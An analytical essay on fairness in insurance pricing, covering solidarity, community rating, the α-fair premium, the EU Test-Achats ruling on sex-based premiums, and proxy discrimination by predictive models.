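
Economists usually recommend compensating people for unchosen disadvantages through taxes, because they think changing insurance prices distorts people's decisions. The legal scholars Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham, whose work *Premium Justice* discusses, think insurance rules can sometimes do this more efficiently. They use the example of people with genetic variants such as those behind Huntington's disease. To compensate these people through taxes, a government would have to identify them and put a monetary value on their shorter lives and higher medical costs. If it instead bans insurers from using genetic information, each of them automatically gets a subsidy equal to the extra premium they would otherwise have paid. Logue and Avraham call this the "invisible redistributive hand".

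Supporters of solidarity admit that sharing costs can fail in two ways. People who know they lack a genetic variant that raises risk may drop out of the pool. Where a variant is common in one community, the other members of that community's insurance pool bear the cost, however poor they are. A single compulsory pool would solve both problems but would also end competition between insurers.

A flat price also subsidises carelessness, which none of these arguments supports. Suppose a device costing 60 a year would make a driver brake earlier and cut their expected loss by 100. Under actuarially fair pricing, the driver saves 40 by installing it. Under community rating, the saving of 100 is spread over 1,000 drivers, so the driver pays 60 to reduce their own premium by 0.10. Chalkias raises the same concern about disaster insurance, where people with subsidised cover may do less to protect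 their homes. An insurer could spread the cost of risks that come from group membership and still offer a discount for the device. This is better than a flat price if the insurer can tell chosen risks from unchosen ones, which is often hard.

### Insurance as a condition of ordinary life

A person may need insurance before they can drive to work or get a mortgage. According to *Premium Justice*, the legal scholar Tom Baker describes insurers as a form of "private governance" because their decisions affect who gets access to housing, transport and business opportunities. If being uninsurable shuts people out of everyday activities, insurance is more than another product that some people can't afford.

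This is a good reason to guarantee affordable cover, but the price need not be the same for everyone. If no driver in the worked portfolio could afford more than 600, the insurer could cap premiums at 600 and add 80 to each premium in group A. The four classes would pay 480, 580, 600 and 600, and the insurer would still collect 550,000. Everyone would be insured, and transfers between drivers would total 40,000 instead of 65,000.

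The strength of these arguments also varies by type of insurance. The case for solidarity is strongest in health insurance, because everyone may need treatment and much of the risk is unchosen. Health insurance also often covers an illness that has already begun, so pricing by risk can amount to charging patients for their own treatment.

Life insurance matters most when a family or a mortgage depends on someone's income. Buyers choose how much cover they want, so a person with bad news from a doctor could buy a very large policy at the shared price. Together, these points favour solidarity up to a limited amount of cover. Britain's government and insurers took that approach in a 2018 code, which lets insurers ask about a predictive genetic test only for Huntington's disease, and only on life policies above £500,000.

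Motor insurance is compulsory in many countries, which strengthens the argument from access and makes a shared price easier to sustain. But careless driving causes crashes that often injure other people, so discounts for careful driving do more good than discounts for healthy genes. The case for solidarity is usually weak in commercial insurance. A flat fire premium would make a bakery subsidise a fireworks warehouse, whose owner could otherwise pass the cost on to customers. But a small shop that cannot open without cover still has a claim to access.

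### Rules that require sharing

The American Affordable Care Act uses a modified form of community rating. Health insurers in the individual and small-group markets may not charge people more for pre-existing conditions, but they may vary premiums by age, tobacco use, location and family size. The oldest adults can pay at most three times as much as the youngest. Healthier people therefore subsidise sicker people of the same age, while younger people keep part of the discount for their lower risk.

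Genetic rules in the United States are narrower. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information in underwriting, but it doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Someone who tests positive for a dangerous variant can therefore keep the same health premium and still struggle to get disability insurance.

In Europe, the "right to be forgotten" protects cancer survivors who need insurance to borrow. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, insurers may not use a cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a consumer loan once a set period has passed since treatment ended. Each member state chooses the period, up to 15 years, and must apply the rule from 20 November 2026. The directive doesn't cover mortgages. France has gone further, with a five-year waiting period for loan insurance since 2022. How much solidarity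 these rules involve depends on the disease, because they subsidize survivors whose risk remains high but only give an actuarially fair price to those whose risk has returned to normal.

### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that people want some risk-based pricing, but object to many of the factors that insurers find useful. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate* (Kiviat, 2021) analyses answers given by 1,095 American adults in February 2019, weighted to represent the country. Respondents read that a car insurer had found that each kind of data predicted claims, then rated how fair it would be to use. *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance* (Dixon and Anderson, 2024) reports a survey of American adults for RAND, a research institute. BenefitsPRO's *Bringing back medical underwriting* (2024) gives the sample size as 867, and Claims Journal (2024) reports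 many of the survey's figures. Carrier Management (2023) covers a third American survey, by the industry-backed Insurance Research Council.

| Factor | Insurance | Share who accept it | Figure from |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Speeding tickets | Car | 75% | Kiviat |
| Claims history | Car | 76% | Carrier Management |
| Tracked braking, turning and acceleration | Car | 50% | Kiviat |
| Data from tracking devices in general | Car | 75% | Carrier Management |
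| Sex | Car | 42% | Carrier Management |
| Credit report or score | Car | 36% | Kiviat |
| Home at higher flood risk | Flood | about 67% | Claims Journal |
| The same, if the owner is poor | Flood | under 40% | Claims Journal |
| Illegal drug use | Health | about 60% | Claims Journal |
| Certain genetic disorders | Health | 6% | Claims Journal |

The gap between 60% for drug use and 6% for genetic disorders suggests that control matters a great deal to people. But they don't approve of pricing by every kind of behaviour. In Kiviat's survey, websites visited, social media activity and grocery purchases scored about as badly as race and sex. Relevance also mattered. Only 36% accepted the use of credit scores in car insurance, compared with 68% in lending, while more people accepted the use of speeding tickets in car insurance than in lending.

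Respondents also disliked categories that put blameless and blameworthy people together. One wrote about driving at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." This objection is sensible as a point about blame but applies less clearly to insurance, since a nurse who drives home at 3 a.m. may face a higher risk of crashing without having done anything wrong.

Many people say they would pay for solidarity. More than half of the RAND respondents preferred a flood scheme that adds $500 or $1,000 to premiums where the risk is low, so that people in riskier places pay less. When rising seas increased the risk, nearly 70% wanted either the federal government to cover the increase or low-risk homeowners to pay far more. Because that figure combines the two options, it can't settle whether taxes or premiums should fund the subsidy. Dixon and Anderson conclude from their results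 that if the public wants large subsidies, governments may not be able to rely on insurance prices to make people prepare for floods.

Dutch respondents were harsher in a survey by Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, in which 999 people rated the fairness of pricing practices from 1 to 5. Only monitoring driving with a tracker and using the car's maximum speed scored above the midpoint of 3. Respondents disliked even a life insurance discount for walking 10,000 steps a day. A burglary insurance premium that varied by neighbourhood, and so made poorer people pay more on average, scored about 1.8, although respondents were not told that the insurer intended this effect.

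The Dutch respondents tended to find a practice fairer when they thought customers could influence the premium. Their fairness ratings were even more closely linked to how logical the practice seemed, which accounted for 84% of the variation. The link may be this strong partly because some people who dislike insurers gave them low marks on every question. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also note that their sample isn't fully representative and that people may buy a cheap policy they have just called unfair. Insurers can use surveys like these to anticipate which factors will cause anger, but a majority can be wrong about what it owes to a minority with high risks.

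### The α-fair premium

Most of these respondents seem to want something between a flat price and a fully individual one. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) traces the idea of a continuum between a "moral" and a "technical" view of insurance to *Fairness and Equality in Insurance Classification* (Thiery and Van Schoubroeck, 2006), and turns it into a formula. *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (Institut Louis Bachelier, 2025) describes a framework that likewise treats solidarity and actuarial fairness as complementary, with causation as a third principle.

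A solidarity rule can limit how much premiums differ within a risk class, a group of people who share the same ordinary rating factors, X. The lowest premium in each class divided by the highest must be at least α, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, nobody pays less than 90% of what anyone else in their class pays. At 0 the insurer can charge actuarially fair prices, and at 1 everyone in the class pays the same. The three-to-one limit on premium differences by age in American health insurance works much like an α of one third.

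A second condition protects the insurer's solvency. For every class x, the premiums must at least cover the expected losses:

Σ p(d | x) × (f(x, d) − E[Y | x, d]) ≥ 0

Here f is the premium, d is a value of the sensitive trait (such as group A or B), p(d | x) is the share of the class with that value, and Σ sums over all the values. Each class's premiums must cover its own costs, which rules out a flat premium of 550 for the whole portfolio in the worked example. Construction workers cost 660 on average, so their premiums would fall short by 110 per worker.

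Among all the prices that meet both conditions, the method picks those that predict losses with the smallest average squared error. Zhang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such set of prices, and that a riskier group never pays less than a safer one in the same class. For the worked portfolio, rounded to whole numbers, the results are:

| Class | Actuarially fair | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | Community rate |
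|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, not in construction | 400 | 433 | 440 | 550 |
| A, in construction | 500 | 608 | 660 | 550 |
| B, not in construction | 600 | 481 | 440 | 550 |
| B, in construction | 700 | 676 | 660 | 550 |

At α = 0.9 the insurer collects about 552,400, which is 2,400 more than the drivers are expected to cost. The solvency condition forbids a shortfall but allows a surplus, which can be large. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two groups of equal size have expected losses of 10 and 100, and α is 0.5. The method charges them 42 and 84. The average premium is therefore 63, while the average expected loss is 55. Low-risk customers each pay 32 more than their expected loss, high-risk customers pay only 16 less than theirs, and the insurer keeps the difference.

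When low risks make up 90% of the pool, they pay 22.31, more than the flat price of 19 they would pay under full sharing. It is hard to see who should welcome such a compromise. Requiring the insurer to break even exactly would fix this, with low risks paying about 17 and high risks about 35, which keeps the same ratio.

The formula also does not set α. Zhang and colleagues suggest plotting how prediction error grows as α rises. In American health insurance data, with sex as the sensitive trait, the error stayed at 10.41 up to α = 0.6 and reached only 10.70 at 0.8, whereas in one of their simulations it had doubled by 0.6. They consider a larger α more defensible where the error barely rises. But the error barely rises when the groups' expected losses are close, so following this advice would mean setting α highest where solidarity makes the least difference.

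Zhang and colleagues call the price at α = 1 "solidarity fair". It equals E[Y | X], the average loss given the ordinary rating factors alone. It shares costs only across the sensitive trait, so no money passes between construction workers and other drivers. Group A's 100 construction workers each pay 660, which is 160 more than their expected loss and 110 more than under community rating. They provide half of the 32,000 that moves from group A to group B, although they make up a fifth of group A. If a regulator added occupation to the sensitive traits, α = 1 would give everyone a price of 550. Otherwise, this version of solidarity won't satisfy an AI builder who thinks that people in dangerous jobs deserve help with their premiums, and the price can still discriminate by proxy, because occupation partly reveals a driver's group.

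## Anti-classification and the Test-Achats ruling

If an insurer deleted the group column from its records for the worked portfolio, it would charge drivers outside construction 440 and construction workers 660. Full sharing within each occupation produces the same two prices, but supporters of anti-classification justify them on the ground that an insurer should not treat people differently because of sex or race. Their rule still moves money from group A to group B, but they can regard that as a side effect.

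### What the rule requires

Let f(x, d) be the premium for someone with permitted rating factors x and protected trait d. Anti-classification requires

f(x, d) = f(x, d′)

for every x and for any two values d and d′ of the trait. In words, two people who differ only in the trait pay the same price. The same condition can govern admission and claims if f stands for the decision to offer a policy or the amount of a payment.

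The rule applies even where the trait predicts losses, and hardly anyone disputes that sex does so in some kinds of insurance. The blog post *Sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels* quotes the UK Supreme Court still referring in 2025 to "the differential risk known to be posed by" women and men drivers. Good evidence of such a difference is irrelevant under anti-classification, whereas it is most of what an insurer needs to justify a higher price under the "unfairly discriminatory" standard in American insurance law.

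The rule sets no limit on the gap between groups. At premiums of 440 and 660, group A pays 484 on average and group B pays 616, because more of group B works in construction. The gap has roughly halved, from 260 to 132, but this will not satisfy someone who wants equal averages.

People also disagree about how much the rule forbids. On a strict reading, an insurer must not record or use the trait at any stage. On a looser one, the insurer may record it, use it to forecast total claims and check its prices for bias, as long as the trait doesn't change what an individual pays. A conventional pricing model can comply with the strict reading if its builders leave out one column. But a language model that reads a doctor's letter about "Mrs Jones" receives her sex as an input, even if nobody entered it on a form.

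### Judging people as individuals

Many people's first objection to sex-based prices is that everyone deserves to be judged as an individual. A careful young man who pays extra because other young men crash has a real grievance, as does a careful young woman who pays extra because other young people crash. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* takes its title phrase from Gabriele Britz, a judge on Germany's constitutional court, and applies it to statistical classes of every kind. Classes based on age, wealth or type of car will each include someone who doesn't behave like the class average.

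Information that looks individual rests on generalisations too, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). An insurer that charges more after two speeding tickets relies on what other people with two tickets went on to do. In *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business* (2014), Lima Rego supports the ban on sex-based pricing but accepts that nobody can make rules, or even think, without generalising. If pricing by sex were wrong simply because it generalises, pricing by age or postcode would be wrong too. A flat price wouldn't avoid generalising either, since it treats each driver as the average of all 1,000.

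Leaving a trait out also makes the remaining classes broader. Group A's construction workers have an expected loss of 500, but under the rule they pay 660, because the insurer treats them like construction workers in general, most of whom belong to group B. An insurer that wanted to judge them as individuals would ask for more information about them, including their group. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reached roughly this conclusion in a 2011 article, arguing that treating someone as an individual can only sensibly mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which sometimes includes the person's sex.

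The philosopener Benjamin Eidelson defines the idea more narrowly in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). On his account, we respect people as individuals when we give proper weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives and don't treat their future choices as determined by their group. A man of 45 with no claims in 25 years could therefore complain if an insurer based his premium on his sex alone. His complaint would be weaker if the insurer had considered both his record and his sex. This is a good argument for considering people's records, but it doesn't justify banning sex as a pricing factor.

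So the rule needs a reason to treat sex and race as special. Schauer offers one that doesn't depend on individuality. People notice these traits easily and tend to give them more weight than the evidence supports, so banning even their accurate use may work better than permitting it in moderation. This argument applies less to a GLM, whose weights come from claims data, than to a human underwriter forming an impression. It probably also applies to language models, because they learn associations from text people wrote, and those associations may not match the insurer's claims experience.

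### Unchosen traits and demeaning treatment

Whether people choose a trait doesn't determine whether anti-classification is supposed to cover it, though lack of choice may be a reason for sharing a cost. Insurers commonly price childhood diabetes and being 19, which people don't choose any more than they choose their sex or race. The law also protects religion, even though people can convert.

Hellman's account, on which discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, works better for race. In 1881 the American insurer Prudential cut the benefits on black customers' life policies by a third while charging the same premiums, citing their higher mortality. In a society that already treated black people as inferior, this plausibly demeaned them even if the mortality tables were accurate.

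It is harder to believe that charging men more for car insurance demeans them. Temming points out in *Case Note* that sex-based pricing has disadvantaged both sexes. Women traditionally paid more for health insurance and got less from pensions, while men paid more for car insurance and for term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set period. Someone who objects only to demeaning treatment could ban the use of race everywhere and still let insurers charge young men more for car insurance.

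A rule that protects both sexes equally has practical advantages, though. Courts don't need to decide which prices demean whom, and a regulator can check compliance by requesting quotes for two customers who differ only in sex.

Lima Rego proposes a test for deciding which accurate generalisations to forbid. When an insurer uses a trait that has historically been a major source of discrimination, it should have to show two things:

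1. The statistical difference has an explanation unrelated to past discrimination.
2. No other known factor would predict the loss better, or about as well with less of a burden on human rights.

Lima Rego thinks that sex fails both parts and that age might pass. In the worked portfolio, pricing by group would fail the first part if group B's extra 200 were due to roads that a city had neglected because the group lived there. The first part gives a more informative reason for a ban than lack of choice does, because it explains why an accurate price can still be objectionable. The second part is harder to apply. A tracking device might predict crashes better than sex does, but people can reasonably disagree about whether having every journey recorded is a smaller burden than paying the average price for one's sex.

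### The EU's rule and its exemption

The EU adopted an anti-classification rule for insurance in 2004 but let countries opt out of it. Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, prohibits differences in individuals' premiums and benefits that result from using sex to calculate them. The ban applied to new contracts from 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let countries permit "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and accurate data supported its use. These countries had to publish the data, keep them up to date and review their decision after five years, but the directive set no end date for the differences. Article 5(3) stopped insurers from charging women more because of the costs of pregnancy and maternity.

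Every member state used the opt-out for life insurance, and most also used it for other kinds of insurance. Belgium used it only for life insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two men, Yann van Vugt and Charles Basselier, challenged the Belgian law. According to Schanze, the men were paying more for life insurance than women of the same age and health. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether Article 5(2) itself was valid.

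The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, had drafted the directive without this exemption, arguing that sex-based premiums violated equal treatment. The Council, which represents the national governments, added it. The Commission later defended the exemption in court, as did every government and EU institution that took part.

### Sex as a stand-in for behaviour

An Advocate General gives the Court an independent opinion before the judges decide. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010), Kokott advised the judges to strike out Article 5(2) and defended anti-classification much more fully than the Court did in its judgment.

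Kokott considered it "perfectly legitimate" for insurers to assess people in groups rather than individually, because nobody can say in advance who will crash or fall ill. But the law determines which groups insurers may use. She thought it obvious that a health insurer could not vary premiums by skin colour, even if the risk of skin cancer varied with it. Pale-skinned customers would presumably pay more in that example, so her objection doesn't depend on harm to a historically oppressed group. She then argued that sex deserves the same protection as race, since people cannot influence it or separate themselves from it and, unlike age, it does not naturally change.

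Kokott also held that the law could permit direct discrimination between men and women only if it was certain that relevant differences existed between them. Mortality and accident tables show a statistical association with sex, but lifespan also depends on work, family, diet, smoking, drinking and sport, and men's and women's habits have become more alike. An insurer that uses sex is therefore using a "substitute criterion" for factors that are harder to record. Kokott accepted neither convenience nor the possibility of higher premiums as a justification, and she noted that nobody in the case had claimed that unisex prices would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

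Habits and circumstances seem to explain much, though perhaps not all, of the difference in lifespan that insurers attributed to sex. Good evidence for this comes from the demographer Marc Luy's comparison of Bavarian monks and nuns, whose daily lives are more alike than those of other men and women. The nuns outlived the monks by only about a year, whereas the gap in the general population was several years.

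However, the same reasoning would count against most rating factors. In car insurance, age is a proxy for inexperience and temperament, and postcode is a proxy for traffic and theft. If insurers may use these proxies, Kokott needs the comparison with race to show why they can't use sex.

Her point about natural change distinguishes sex from age. A driver who pays extra at 20 can expect cheaper insurance at 40, and if the pricing rules stay the same, everyone who drives for long enough gets both the surcharge and the discount. A driver's sex doesn't change with age in this way. But neither does a lifelong disability, which EU law continued to let insurers use.

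### Why the Court struck out the exemption

The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, delivered on 1 March 2011, reached Kokott's result by a shorter route:

1. Equal treatment means treating comparable situations alike, unless there is an objective reason not to.
2. Whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question.
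3. The directive's purpose in insurance was to introduce unisex premiums, and it described departures from them as "exemptions". It therefore assumed that men and women were in comparable situations.
4. An exemption without a time limit could last indefinitely, which would work against that purpose.
5. Article 5(2) was therefore incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between men and women.

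The Council had argued that men and women are not comparable insurance customers when their risks differ, so charging them different prices treats different cases differently. The Court replied, in effect, that the directive already treated them as comparable. It did not rule on whether sex is a proxy for behaviour. It gave countries and insurers a transitional period, and the exemption ended on 21 December 2012.

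The ruling is a weaker precedent for anti-classification than its fame suggests. Kokott accepted that the Council could in principle have left insurance out of the directive. There would then have been no stated purpose for an exemption to contradict. Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling* likewise blames how lawmakers wrote the directive, and complains that the judges did not address how private insurance works.

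The treatment of age also shows how much depended on the wording of the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines* (2011) on how insurers should apply the directive say that a law could permit age-based premiums indefinitely if it recognised from the start that people of different ages are not in comparable situations. The Commission may be right about the law, but it would be strange if the fairness of a price depended on whether a legislature had justified it as an exemption from equal treatment or on the ground that the groups differ.

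Schanze thinks the judges chose the easy solution. The directive contained a general rule and an exception that contradicted it, and they deleted the exception without examining whether the rule made sense. He also objects that a unisex price is itself a generalisation. A woman who buys life insurance now pays partly for the higher mortality of men, and she may consider that as unjust as the men considered their old premiums. Finally, he argues that anti-discrimination law exists to protect people whom society has denied respect or rights, and that two men with high life insurance premiums are unlikely to be among them.

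These objections work against anyone who says that sex-based prices are wrong because they generalise. They are less effective against Kokott, who allowed insurers to generalise but objected to their doing so by sex. The law can also protect everyone from classification by sex, even if the main reason for the rule is how women were treated in the past.

Schanze's complaint about the Court's role is more persuasive. Because the judgment rests on fundamental rights, no national parliament can reverse it, and he thinks the Court should have investigated the consequences before deciding so finally. He cites a survey in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland in which consumers considered sex-based pricing far less discriminatory than the Court did, although sex and age were still the least accepted criteria. A few paragraphs about a directive's drafting are a weak basis for settling the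 question permanently, even though EU legislators had already chosen unisex premiums as the general rule. Lima Rego, who welcomes the result, also criticises the Court for saying too little about what separates acceptable distinctions from discrimination.

### American pensions and a Canadian driver

To support her position, Kokott told the judges that the US Supreme Court had rejected sex-based pensions more than 30 years earlier. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer required women to pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for more years. Women therefore took home less pay than men who earned the same salary. The Court held that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans sex discrimination in employment. It reasoned that the Act protects individuals,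 and that even a true generalisation about women doesn't justify penalising a woman to whom it doesn't apply.

That is the argument from individuality again, and it has the same difficulty, because when the women paid their contributions, nobody could know which of them would die early. The *Manhart* opinion contains a better argument. Group insurance commonly covers "the flabby and fit" on equal terms, so the fit subsidise the flabby, and few people object. The judges thought only habit made a subsidy between men and women seem less fair. Temming recounts that Advocate General Van Gerven repeated this argument in a European pensions case in 1993.

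In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), women paid in the same amounts as men but received smaller monthly pensions. Arizona had arranged for private insurers to pay the pensions, and all of these insurers used separate mortality tables for men and women. The Supreme Court held that this was also illegal. An employer could not avoid its duty to pay men and women equally by hiring an insurer to make the distinction.

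Both rulings concern employers and did not stop insurers from using sex in policies they sell directly to the public. Lima Rego notes that Canada has made a similar distinction between the workplace and the insurance market. But the Affordable Care Act ended sex-based premiums for individual and small-group health insurance in 2014, and Montana had banned them for all types of insurance when Schanze wrote in 2013.

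Europe ended up with almost the reverse arrangement. The Commission's guidelines state that *Test-Achats* did not affect occupational pensions, which come under a separate directive that allowed different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justified them. A European insurer could therefore no longer quote a woman a lower annuity than a man in the open market, but some workplace schemes could still pay her less. The American position has a clearer rationale, because pensions are part of pay and equal pay is a long-standing principle. The European position seems to result more from which directive happened to cover each product.

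Canada's Supreme Court was more permissive in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario (Human Rights Commission)* (1992). A single man in his early twenties had complained that Zurich charged him more for car insurance than it would charge a young woman or a married man. Ontario's human rights code banned discrimination by age, sex and marital status, but allowed insurers to make such distinctions on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". The majority held that a distinction was reasonable if it followed a sound and accepted insurance practice and there was no practical alternative. Zurich won because the industry had not collected the data needed to price young drivers another way.

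The dissenting judges objected that insurers should not benefit from failing to look for alternatives. That seems right, and the majority also warned the industry that it could not rely on the old categories forever. Unlike a flat ban, the *Zurich* test becomes stricter as data improve. An insurer that can track braking, mileage and night driving would find it much harder to claim that it has no alternative to using the driver's sex.

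### What European insurers could still do

In its guidelines, the Commission adopts the looser reading of anti-classification. Sex must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals, but insurers may still use it for other purposes.

| Practice | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Charging a man and a woman different premiums because of their sex | Banned |
| Using sex to calculate reserves or monitor the mix of customers | Allowed |
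| Using sex in reinsurance prices | Allowed if individuals' prices don't differ as a result |
| Aiming advertisements at one sex | Allowed |
| Taking sex into account when interpreting medical information | Allowed |
| Selling cover for prostate or uterine cancer alone | Allowed under certain conditions |
| Pricing car insurance by engine size | Allowed |
| Pricing car insurance by the driver's height or weight | Not allowed |

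The ban covers only new contracts. It applies to an offer an insurer made before 21 December 2012 if the customer accepted it on or after that date, but not to an old policy that renews automatically. Kokott had wanted existing policies to change too, after three years. Temming reports an estimate by German actuaries that including those policies would have required reserves of about 30 billion euros.

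The medical exception departs from the formula f(x, d) = f(x, d′). A family history of breast cancer affects a woman's risk more than a man's, and the waist-to-hip ratio that indicates obesity differs between the sexes. A man and a woman who give the same answers on a medical form may therefore pay different premiums. The Commission cites physiological differences to justify this. This is medically sensible, but it means an insurer can't comply simply by hiding the customer's sex from everyone who assesses the application.

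The permission to advertise also lets insurers sort customers by sex. An insurer can't charge women less for an identical policy, but it can advertise where mostly women will see it and so attract a mix of customers who cost less to insure. National law may be stricter. In slides on Irish law, Grennan (2012) notes that publishing an advertisement that indicates an intention to discriminate is an offence, and gives "cheap insurance for ladies" as an example.

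The most consequential permission lets insurers keep using factors that correlate with sex, as long as they are "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission accepts engine size, even though men on average drive cars with larger engines. It does not accept a driver's size or weight, presumably because these would predict crashes mainly by indicating the driver's sex. A neutral factor that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination, which an insurer can justify by showing that the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary.

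Few factors are as clear as engine size or body weight. In a slide presentation, Grennan asks whether nursing justifies a lower premium or is merely a proxy for being a woman. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns in *Test Achats* that charging builders more could be indirect discrimination because most builders are men, even if builders do have more crashes. The firm regards shoe size as a plainly unlawful proxy. The guidelines offer no numerical threshold. Schanze notes that the economic consultancy Oxera argued in a study that policymakers would need to specify how strongly a factor must predict risk, given how closely it correlates with sex. He expects any such rule to be hard to write and to encourage insurers to look for loopholes.

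### Forecasts and what happened to prices

Before the ban took effect, the industry commissioned several forecasts. The Association of British Insurers commissioned Oxera's *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010). Germany's insurance association paid for a later study of several European countries, which Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) summarises. Life Insurance International reports results from both studies.

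| Market | Product | Forecast for women | Forecast for men |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EU sample | Life insurance premium, age 40 | +30% or more | – |
| EU sample | Motor premium, age 20 | +11% or more | – |
| EU sample | Annuity income, age 65 | – | −5% or more |
| UK | Life insurance premium | up to +20% | −10% |
| UK | Motor premium, under 25 | +25% | – |
| UK | Annuity rate near retirement | +6% | −8% |
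| Spain and Poland | Life insurance premium | about +40% | −13% |
| Czech Republic | Life insurance premium | about +60% | about −17% |

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011), the British professional body, expected premiums for women drivers aged 17 to 20 to rise by around 40% if insurers averaged the two sexes' prices, and by much more if they raised women's prices to match men's.

The percentages make the losses look larger than the gains. The British life insurance forecast implies that if a woman paid 100 before the ban, a man paid about 133, and both would now pay 120. Her premium rises by 20 while his falls by 13. If men and women bought equal amounts of cover, the break-even price would be about 117, so the forecast implies either that men buy more cover or that insurers add a margin. Most of the change is a transfer between customers, as Kokott had expected.

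The first reports after the ban were gloomier. On 11 January 2013, three weeks after it took effect, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran the headline "More expensive for all". According to Schanze, the article reported a study in which the sex that had previously paid more gained very little, while some of those who had paid less faced dramatic increases. Schanze regards insurers as the winners. At that point, though, insurers did not yet know which customers a unisex price would attract, so they had reason to add a margin in case mainly high-risk customers bought. Competition could reduce that margin later, so we can't infer the long-run cost of unisex pricing from these early prices.

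Motor insurance had already worked without sex-based premiums in some countries before *Test-Achats*. An annex to the Commission's guidelines lists at least seven member states, including Belgium and the Netherlands, whose law had not allowed them. This counts against fears that a car insurance market can't function without pricing by sex, though it doesn't show that the ban had no drawbacks elsewhere.

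The ruling also had a less visible effect on other rating factors. Oxera predicted that insurers would turn to psychometric tests, more detailed medical information, lifestyle data and devices that track driving. Kokott would presumably prefer the tracking devices, since they measure the behaviour for which sex is only a proxy, but customers lose some privacy. *Sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels* argues that new data will probably not change insurance much, because a factor that matters for pricing is usually large and easy to find. If so, insurers that can no longer use sex may recover more of the missing information from factors they already have than from new ones.

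In a 2015 paper, Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, looked for this in British car insurance by comparing quotes for young drivers in different occupations before and after the ban. Prices for those in mostly male jobs rose relative to prices for those in mostly female ones. Insurers may not have intended this, because refitting a model without the driver's sex can shift weight onto occupation automatically. In the worked portfolio, construction work adds 100 to a driver's expected loss, but once the insurer stops using group, construction workers pay 220 more than other drivers.

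## Proxy discrimination: when neutral data stand in for a protected trait

In the worked portfolio, construction workers pay 220 more than other drivers, but only 100 of that is due to the work itself. The other 120 is due to their group, even though the insurer never enters group into the model. These prices satisfy anti-classification, but many people who wanted the insurer to stop using group would feel cheated by them. They call this problem proxy discrimination, a term people also use for practices that need quite different responses.

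### Masking, proxies and real causes

Some firms deliberately choose a neutral factor because it lets them sort people by a trait they are not allowed to use. The best-known example of this practice, called masking, is redlining. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, recount how American financial firms turned to redlining after laws banned open discrimination by race. Studies later found that the risks in redlined districts did not justify the treatment. Most anti-discrimination laws already forbid masking, so the main difficulty is proving the firm's intent.

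An insurer can also use a proxy without meaning to. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) gives the example of a car insurance model that uses data on purchases from a men's clothing store. These purchases predict claims only because most of the buyers are men, so an insurer that already knew its customers' sex would learn nothing from them.

Other factors cause losses and are merely more common in one group. If men brake hard more often than women, an insurer that prices by hard braking will charge men more on average. But hard braking would still predict crashes among men alone and among women alone.

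Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members often have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the customers who pay the surcharge are black, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that controlled for race.

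An insurer can test for this by adding the trait to the model and checking whether the factor loses predictive power. Many factors will lose some but not all of it. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) contrast a customer's native language, which may predict claims only by revealing ethnicity, with diabetes, which directly raises medical costs but is also more common in some ethnic groups. Construction work is like diabetes, so banning it as a rating factor would remove the real 100 along with the other 120.

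### Why models find substitutes

Prince and Schwarcz argue that AI makes unintentional proxy discrimination much more common. A predictive model gives weight to anything that correlates with claims, whether or not anyone can explain the correlation. If the law removes a trait that predicts claims, and no permitted factor measures the same risk more directly, factors that correlate with the trait become more useful to the model. Removing the obvious substitutes only shifts the weight to less obvious ones, such as what people watch on television or how they spend their money. They call the result "virtually inevitable", but how the problem develops depends on why the trait predicts losses:

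| Why the trait predicts losses | Example | Likely effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| It causes them | The gene for Huntington's disease | The model finds more accurate substitutes for the trait |
| It stands in for a cause that insurers can't yet measure well | Sex standing in for careful driving | The problem shrinks only if the data measure the cause itself |
| It stands in for a cause that insurers could measure but haven't | Sex standing in for smoking in life insurance | The model no longer needs the trait or a substitute for it |

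All three can occur together, and probably do in the case of women's longer lives.

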